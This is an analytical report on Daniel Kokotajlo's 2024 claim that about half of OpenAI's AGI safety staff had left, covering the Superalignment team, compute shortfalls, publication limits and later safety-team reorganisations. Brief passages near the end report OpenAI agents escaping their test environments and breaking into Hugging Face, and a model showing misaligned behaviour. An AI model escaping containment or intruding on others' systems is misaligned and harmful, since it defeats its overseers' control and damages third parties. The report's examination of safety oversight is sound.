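# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left

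## What Kokotajlo said in August 2024 and what led up to it

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI researcher who worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 until April 2024. In an interview published by Fortune on 26 August 2024, he said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If both estimates are exact, 14 people had left, or 47 per cent. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", rather than walking out together, as OpenAI turned toward products and revenue.

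Goldman paraphrases the two numbers and names ten of the people who had left, but does not list the 30. The numbers measure only how many people left. They don't show whether those people left because they were "giving up" or how their leaving affected the work.

### AGI safety and the Superalignment team

OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. It has also used a looser description, systems "generally smarter than humans", which TIME first attributed to Kokotajlo in a September 2024 profile and then corrected. AGI safety is work on keeping such future systems from causing catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. It differs from work on the faults of current products, such as a chatbot that produces racist language or helps someone write malware, but the two overlap. Goldman points out that researchers who worried mainly about AGI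 developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models.

OpenAI's best-known effort on the long-term problem was the Superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), explains the reasoning. Developers usually make a language model behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could not do reliably with a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI wrote that it had no way of steering or controlling such a system. The announcement dealt with superintelligence, a level well above AGI, because OpenAI was unsure how fast the technology would move and chose the harder target.

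The plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining research. People would first need reasons to trust it, so the team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models apply what they learn under supervision to tasks that nobody can check. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internals. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

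Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years, and in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast episode from that month, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had already secured, a promise that later became a separate grievance. The company also said that the team's work came on top of existing work on the safety of current models. Closing the team would therefore end what the company had called its "chief basic research bet" on controlling AI more capable than people, but not all safety work at OpenAI.

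### The board crisis of November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal. Within days, 745 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and issued a public apology. Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

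The directors removed from the board were the ones most concerned with safety, though Lawfare observed that at the time all this could perhaps be read as corporate politics of a kind that might happen anywhere. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had worried about OpenAI's culture and thought of leaving before the crisis, but that the removal of those directors "sort of sealed the deal". He also said that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, seemed to have been "consolidating power" ever since. This was his impression as an employee, and he admitted that he had no view of what went on behind the scenes.

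### Kokotajlo's exit and the equity

Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI. A June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives the fullest account of his time there. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, he had expected AGI around 2050. By the summer of 2024, he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against the risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems neared human level.

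When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its standard exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox had seen the document, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted her description of it. Those who signed promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Those who declined could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, The Decoder reported.

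After Vox published its report in May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also freed most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo later confirmed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had kept his equity, which he had expected to forfeit when he refused to sign. He said he had been "very tempted to just take the money". His family would have been comfortable either way, so the alternative was to sign and give the money to causes such as safety research. He and his wife decided on principle that he should refuse.

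Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, since it would be odd to stake most of his family's wealth on the freedom to criticise OpenAI for opinions he did not hold. But he could still have miscounted, or defined "AGI safety" differently from a colleague. He had left the company four months before the interview appeared, so he must have learned of the later departures from friends or public announcements. Having risked so much over his low opinion of OpenAI, he was also not a neutral judge of how many people it had lost. The figures may still be right, but they need independent support.

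### The end of the Superalignment team

Other people had left by then. William Saunders, a research engineer on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, for leaking information, so his departure was not a case of giving up.

The heads of the team resigned on 14 May. Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". They gave very different public reasons. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, quotes Sutskever as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and reports that he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. His statement is limited evidence of his views, since OpenAI's exit terms at the time penalised criticism but not praise. Still, nothing in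 it suggests that he had given up on the company.

Leike explained his resignation three days later in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the posts the same day. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Over the past years, he said, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He ended by appealing to the colleagues he was leaving to change the culture themselves.

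The same day, 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into the company's wider research. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities. Schulman had also left by the time of the Fortune interview, and Goldman lists him among the departures.

### The rest of the interview

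Kokotajlo could not account for every resignation, but he suspected that the others who left broadly shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails". Leike's posts fit that explanation well enough. But Sutskever's farewell does not, and Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave, so Kokotajlo was probably right about only some of them.

He also said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was considered fit to publish. This complaint matters more for the state of the research than the headcount does, because the field also loses out when a researcher stays but cannot publish. It is also harder to check, because Goldman's article gives no example of a paper that OpenAI delayed or watered down. That may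 be partly because Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when OpenAI hired him.

In June, Kokotajlo had helped to organise an open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a "right to warn" the public without fear of retaliation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the same lack of specifics in their warnings and suggested that the signatories' secrecy agreements might explain it. The August figures were an improvement because an outsider can at least try to check a count of people.

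Kokotajlo also discussed SB 1047 in the interview. California's legislature was about to vote on the bill, which would set safety rules for the most powerful AI models, and OpenAI had publicly opposed it. Kokotajlo and Saunders had written to the bill's sponsor that the company's objections "do not seem in good faith". He told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was "in some sense" a betrayal of a plan from 2022. As he described the plan, OpenAI and others in the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then offer the results as a template for law.

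He warned those who stayed about groupthink. He argued that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on what they stand to gain, so it is no surprise when AI companies conclude that humanity would benefit from their winning the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". This is a reason to discount insiders' confidence, but it does not show that they are mistaken, and former employees who left over the same worry can fall into groupthink too. Goldman also included the views of Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who thought the worry was overblown. They held in 2024 that AGI was decades away, and on that view the loss of a dozen or so AGI safety staff would not matter much.

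Kokotajlo acknowledged that some safety research continued at OpenAI after the Superalignment team closed. He still had friends working on AGI safety there, and some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where the company let them work on similar projects. He did not regret joining OpenAI and thought he had "probably made a positive difference" there; his only regret was that he had not left sooner.

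### OpenAI's reply

Fortune first ran the story without a response from OpenAI. On 27 August it added a statement from a company spokesperson, but did not remove a later line saying that OpenAI had not responded. The spokesperson said that OpenAI was proud of its history of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The company agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

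The spokesperson defended OpenAI's record and general method, but neither confirmed nor denied that there had been about 30 people or that about 16 were left. The spokesperson also did not say why anyone had left or who was carrying on the work, and did not respond to the complaint about publishing.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, had given the New York Times almost exactly the same statement in June, in response to the open letter, which accused AI companies of secrecy and contained no headcount. OpenAI's silence on the figures is therefore at most weak evidence for Kokotajlo's claim. The company had the personnel records and could have corrected him in a sentence, but its press office was reusing a stock statement and may never have checked them.

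## How far the count can be trusted

Kokotajlo's estimates of 30 and 16 put the loss at 47 per cent, but in a group this small, an error of one or two people changes the result noticeably. If 28 people had shrunk to 17, the loss would be 39 per cent, and if 32 had shrunk to 15, it would be 53 per cent. The 30 looks rounded, while the 16 looks more like a count of names, so the starting size is probably less reliable. Keeping the 16 and varying the original group from 25 to 35 gives a loss of between 36 and 54 per cent. "Nearly half" reasonably describes the middle of that range, but the figures don't support anything more exact.

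### Checking the figure against names

Goldman named ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. In May 2024 the journalist Shakeel Hashim had posted a list of seven safety staff who had recently left OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Kokotajlo himself. Together the lists contain 15 different names, one more than Kokotajlo's figures imply.

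Some of that close match is luck. Kokotajlo may not have counted himself. He may also have left out O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, and Schulman, who had helped to launch ChatGPT and took over Leike's responsibilities only in May. Without those three, the list falls to 12. But at least four more people from the Superalignment team or close to it had left by the end of September 2024, including the researchers Carroll Wainwright and Ryan Lowe, and adding them to the 15 makes at least 19. The names are good evidence that OpenAI lost a dozen or more safety staff within a year, but confirming the percentage would require a list of the original 30.

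### Who counts as AGI safety staff

The 30 were people "working on issues related to AGI safety", which is not the name of any team. On the narrowest reading, they were the Superalignment team. Leike told AXRP in July 2023 that the team had about 20 members and might have 30 by the end of the year. If it reached 30, it would account for Kokotajlo's whole count, leaving no room for governance researchers like him, the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, or the Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. If it stayed nearer 20, the 30 could also include about ten people from governance. The second reading seems more likely because Kokotajlo is unlikely to have left out his own colleagues, but he has not been specific enough to confirm it.

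The choice of definition matters because the departures were concentrated in one place. As a hypothetical example, if a broader definition added 20 people from Preparedness and policy, three of whom had left, the share lost would fall from 47 per cent (14 out of 30) to 34 per cent (17 out of 50).

The phrase "only about 16 left" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 16 of the original 30 remained, or that 16 people were doing the work in August, including any recent hires. On the first reading, if OpenAI had hired six replacements, 22 people would have been doing the work, a drop of 27 per cent. On the second, if six of the 16 were new hires, only ten of the original group would have remained and two-thirds would have gone. Kokotajlo also did not say whether the 16 included the people who had moved to other teams.

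Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, and some of the newcomers probably worked on AGI safety. But the growth makes the loss look worse. If the AGI safety staff shrank from 30 people to 16, their share of the workforce fell from 3.9 per cent to 0.9 per cent. To keep the same share, the group would have had to grow to about 66.

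### Attempts to confirm it

Business Insider could not confirm Kokotajlo's figures. The nearest thing to a later count is a survey question in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit worried about extreme risks from AI, grades the main developers. The institute asks each company how many full-time researchers and engineers work in teams that focus mainly on technical AI safety research. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI replied that it had "multiple teams" and gave no number. In December, according to the institute, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as the leader of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as the leader of Alignment, and listed seven subteams and projects, from interpretability to testing for dangerous capabilities, but again gave no number.

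Anthropic, also a large company, gave no number in December either. Among smaller developers, Elon Musk's xAI reported four people in July, and the Chinese company Z.ai reported between 20 and 30 in December.

An answer from OpenAI would not have settled whether Kokotajlo's count was right, because the survey defines safety staff differently. It covers only technical staff, so governance researchers such as Kokotajlo would not count. It includes people who work on the safety of current products, whom he left out. It also assigns each person to a primary team, so it would not count a former Superalignment researcher who continued the same work inside a product group.

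### How other outlets changed the claim

Several outlets repeated the claim inaccurately. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the numbers to the Superalignment team and said 16 people remained on it, though OpenAI had dissolved it three months earlier. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the…* also applied them to Superalignment. It put the loss at "almost half" in one place and "more than half" in another, and said Kokotajlo left OpenAI in early 2023, more than a year before he did. Obsolete, citing Fortune, wrote that "more than half" of the employees focused on AGI safety had left.

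"More than half" is a small error, and it may even be true, given the margins on both estimates. Dropping the word "AGI" matters more, because Kokotajlo made no claim about the people who worked on the safety of current models. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* began with the right group but then referred to "around half of the company's safety researchers".

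Fortune itself made the same change. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that it was already clear in August that about half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left, without mentioning Kokotajlo. Within two months, Fortune had presented one former employee's estimate for a group of 30 as an established fact about a larger group. All of these articles rely on a single interview, so they are not additional evidence for the estimate.

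### Comparison with ordinary turnover

People leave technology companies all the time, and OpenAI retains a smaller share of its staff than some rivals. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers across the industry, calculated the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same company two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

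A company that steadily loses a third of its staff over two years loses about an eighth of them in eight months. Kokotajlo was describing roughly the first eight months of 2024, so ordinary turnover at OpenAI would have taken about four people from a group of 30. Fourteen departures is more than three times that, and even the low estimate, 11 out of 28, is about three times the expected loss. Across the company, at least 56 of the 770 people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, or 7 per cent, had left by late September 2024. The true figure must be higher, since outsiders could verify only some departures, but it would have to be several times higher to match the share Kokotajlo gave for safety staff.

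AGI safety staff seem to have left unusually fast, but the comparison is rough. It also treats the departures as independent, which they were not. When both leaders of a team resign in the same week and the company then dissolves the team, some of the other members will leave regardless of their views on AGI.

The departures seem to have begun before 2024. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Miles Brundage, later the head of AGI Readiness, had written with colleagues. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, five were still there in October 2024, though some people may have been counted twice. At SignalFire's retention rate, about 11 would have remained after five years. Several of those who left did so to found Anthropic.

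OpenAI was gaining researchers overall in 2025. Fortune (2026) cites data from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, showing that OpenAI added 5.7 researchers and advanced engineers that year for every one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic and three at Meta. These ratios don't separate safety staff from everyone else, so they can't show whether OpenAI replaced the people Kokotajlo was talking about.

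### Why the 15 left

An unusual departure rate is a reason to suspect a common cause, but Kokotajlo's explanation, that people were "giving up", needs evidence about the people who left. Here is what the 15 named leavers did next and the reasons they gave.

| Person | What came next | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic | Disagreement with leadership over priorities |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders | Criticised OpenAI publicly | Lost trust in the company |
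| Jeffrey Wu | Criticised OpenAI publicly | Objected to the profit motive, two months after leaving |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence | A personally meaningful project |
| John Schulman | Joined Anthropic | More alignment research and hands-on work |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | Became its director of research |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | | Reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks |
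| Burns, Kirchner, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov | Several reportedly joined Anthropic | None in Fortune's article |

Only the first four people clearly support Kokotajlo's account. He and Saunders wrote in their letter about SB 1047 that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems", as The Decoder reported. Wu, who left in July, told Vox in September that the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit had been "reinterpreted to be fully aligned with profit", a remark that Obsolete quotes. He was responding to news of OpenAI's planned restructuring, so this complaint may not be the reason he resigned.

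Schulman was friendlier. In *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports that he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to technical work, and that he was confident OpenAI would thrive without him. Still, he was a cofounder responsible for alignment, and he thought he could do more of it at a competitor. He had also said before leaving that AGI might be possible in two or three years. That agrees with Kokotajlo's suspicion that those who left believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, but not with his suspicion that they believed it was unready.

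The six who gave no reason for leaving cannot be assumed to have been either contented or disillusioned. Saunders, who resigned in February, at first declined to say why, but by August he was accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility. Until May, the company's exit terms also gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

The moves to Anthropic are also weak evidence that people had lost faith in OpenAI. A researcher who had, but still wanted to work on advanced AI, might well go to Anthropic, which has its own safety teams. But many people with no particular interest in safety went there too. Fortune (2025) reports SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. SignalFire partly attributed this to Anthropic being the "hot new startup", and the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11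 to one in Anthropic's favor.

The November 2023 staff letter calling on the board to resign gives a hint of what the leavers thought before they left. The last leaked list of signatures had 702 names and was missing 68 employees. Nine of the 15 leavers were among those 68, where one or two would be expected by chance. At least 28 per cent of all 68 had left the company by late September 2024, compared with at least 5 per cent of the first 505 to sign. This suggests that many of the leavers already had doubts about Altman months before Leike complained of "shiny products". But many members of the Superalignment team reportedly never signed, so those who stayed may have had the same doubts. The shared document also reportedly crashed, which slowed signing, so the order of signatures is a poor guide to enthusiasm. Leike, one of the nine, had publicly said that the board should resign, so a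 missing name did not always mean support for the board.

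## The case that safety work at OpenAI could no longer be done properly

Losing 14 people out of 30 does not by itself stop the other 16 from working, but several former employees have argued that OpenAI also made the work very hard to do. They complained about computing power, the standing of safety teams inside the company, the freedom to publish, and how OpenAI builds and releases its models. Different people made these complaints over more than two years, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

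### Compute

Much alignment research consists of experiments on large models, so a team with few chips can't do much of it. The Superalignment team planned to automate the research, which required more chips than most alignment work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a share of the computing power OpenAI had already obtained, so it would not grow as the company bought more.

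*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received that share, citing a half-dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said the team received far less through OpenAI's regular quarterly budget. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

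In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute (the blogger thezvi reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*). One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The two articles may share some sources, so between six and ten people in total reported the shortfall.

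The 20 per cent is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the 1 to 2 per cent is a share of the company's compute, apparently as it stood when the team was working. If OpenAI's total had doubled by then, 1 to 2 per cent of it would equal 2 to 4 per cent of the July 2023 amount.

The size of the shortfall depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Two to 4 per cent is a small fraction of 20 but not far below 5. Under the third schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team.

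When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her answer makes the generous readings hard to believe, since she would presumably have said the team was on schedule if she had thought so. Leike told The New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. It came closest to defending its priorities in May 2024, when Altman and Brockman posted a reply to Leike. They wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. That is a respectable view of safety research. It would have been a good reason not to promise a fifth of the company's compute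 to a team working on future systems, but it doesn't excuse breaking the promise.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said that the team had struggled from the beginning. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, never returned to work after the crisis. The shortage may therefore have been partly a result of the team's weak position in the company.

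### The standing of safety teams

Superalignment was the first of several safety groups that OpenAI disbanded. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of a senior safety role. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any power.

The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years at OpenAI. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage arranged for some of its projects to pass to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. OpenAI disbanded that team too in February 2026, reassigning its members and making Achiam "chief futurist", as Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Some of Brundage's projects may therefore have lost their host team twice in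 16 months.

In July 2026 Achiam told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years. The same week Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving too. Zeff, who broke the news in Wired, reported that OpenAI had just reorganised its safety teams to report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders.

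Critics argue that a separate team can do things that scattered researchers can't, because it has its own budget and its leader can object to a launch without first persuading the person responsible for it. A researcher who moves to another group may keep the same interests but now has a manager with other goals. When The New Yorker asked to speak to people working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or something close to it, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", though he said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Tech Brew, which summarised the investigation, called his answer vague. One representative's confused answer is weak evidence about a research programme, but Altman's carries more weight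 because he decides what the company funds.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued the opposite. He wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, creating "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In the statement that Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) also carries, he said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and the choices that shaped its behaviour are hard to undo, whereas a team that works alongside the trainers can change the data or the rewards. Chen was also handing safety to someone with experience in it, since Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment.

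The executive turnover that summer also makes the departures harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the exits of Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety lead Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. But the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also left within about a month of one another, as OpenAI prepared to go public, so the company wasn't singling out safety. One source described the executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

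Chen's reasoning fits Safety Systems well, since most of its work concerns a particular model being prepared for release. The drawback is that the same executive is now responsible for both research progress and objections to it. OpenAI made the change in the week it released GPT-5.6, which the company itself said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour. The reasoning doesn't fit AGI Readiness at all, because the technology that team studied did not exist yet and its members had no training run to join.

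### Freedom to publish

Two months after Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing, Brundage gave a similar reason for resigning. He was a better witness in one respect, because he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules. He said that he had not always agreed with where OpenAI set its limits and that it was reasonable for a company to have some, "but for me the constraints have become too much".

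He also wanted independence. He wrote that warnings that AI was advancing fast and dangerously were "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", so the same research might persuade more people if it came from a nonprofit than from even a very permissive company.

Publishing matters more for some kinds of safety work than for others. Making a model refuse dangerous requests is useful even if nobody outside the company hears about it, but policy research meant for legislators and rival companies is useful only if it reaches them. Brundage had also been advising OpenAI's executives and board, and wrote that he had already told them a fair amount about what the company needed to do. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

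Meyer suggests another motive for Brundage's departure. His job had narrowed over the years from testing methods and current policy to AGI alone, while OpenAI hired senior political figures to run much of the policy work. Losing his economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not mention this in his post, but it is compatible with the reason he gave, since someone with less and less to do inside the company would mind a limit on outside publication more.

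OpenAI did not dispute the constraints. Its spokesperson said Brundage's move would let him have an impact "on a wider scale" and that the company was excited to learn from his work. OpenAI also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

In his farewell, Brundage told colleagues that working at OpenAI was "an incredibly high impact opportunity, now more than ever", and that the company needed employees who cared about its mission. He was pleased that it was increasing its investment in safety culture. He also said that those who stayed had an obligation to speak up, and thought that people overestimated the downsides of doing so. He may have chosen his words to avoid scaring off future safety staff. Even so, he is unlikely to have encouraged people to work there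 if he thought all safety work at OpenAI had become pointless.

### Process and culture

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on Brundage's AGI Readiness team, left soon after it closed. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he cofounded, after his lawyers called her as a witness. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their charitable mission to enrich themselves. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. She worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When her team closed, she could have looked for another job in the company but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without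 that kind of work being done".

The message she posted when she left in 2024 supports this account, though its tone is warmer. She wrote that she was glad OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", including work on whether AI systems might be conscious, and that it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue it.

Her testimony also covered the release of GPT-4 in India before an internal safety review. According to the New Yorker account that thezvi quotes, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time, released an early version of the chatbot there without completing the required review. Altman spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Tasha McCauley, then a director, found out when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the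 time, said that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft was responsible for the release, but it counts against OpenAI that its directors learned of it by chance, because a review process offers little protection if skipped reviews go unreported.

Campbell also conceded that developing commercial AI products takes enormous computing power, though she said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She accepted that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, which was awkward for Musk but doesn't show that OpenAI's approach was good enough.

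OpenAI's side had its own witnesses on safety. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. He estimated that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That is far more than the 16 Kokotajlo counted, but Kolter included people who build guardrails for current products, write policies for models and investigate misuse. Achiam testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for saying that Musk's plan to race toward AGI was reckless. Achiam had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and less than two months after testifying he told colleagues that he was leaving.

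On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims on that ground, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

David Robinson's criticism went beyond any single breach of procedure. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, including the safety reports for 12 launches, and resigned after three and a half years. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that the failures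 grow as the systems become more capable, and cited the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

The argument does not depend on anyone being careless or dishonest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". Learning from mistakes works as long as each mistake is small enough to recover from. Robinson thought that this was ceasing to be true of AI, and that developers should instead work like nuclear plants or busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

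A weakness of his comparison is that engineers understand how aircraft and reactors fail partly because they have investigated many accidents, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. Small failures under close observation may be the only way to build one. Robinson seems to recognise part of this difficulty, since he also called for a new science of controlling such systems. But the objection supports careful experiments in sealed environments, whereas the agents that reached Hugging Face had escaped from theirs.

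OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said the company was strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) supports his claim about pausing and holding back models, noting that OpenAI had just cancelled a model over problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced systems. Most of the measures Pusateri listed would help OpenAI notice and respond to failures more quickly. Stronger security comes closer to what Robinson asked for, but Pusateri did not address Robinson's point about hiring people from other dangerous industries.

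Robinson concluded that much of the solution was "stronger incentives for safety" from outside the company. Steven Adler, who had led safety research for OpenAI's product launches, had reached a similar view when he left in late 2024 after four years. In a post quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. If Adler is right, a researcher who moves from OpenAI to a competitor will face the same problem there.

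### Which arguments show that the work was impossible

The compute argument shows that one team was badly short of compute. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, although a source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The shortage may well have made the team's main plan impossible, but researchers whose questions needed less compute could carry on.

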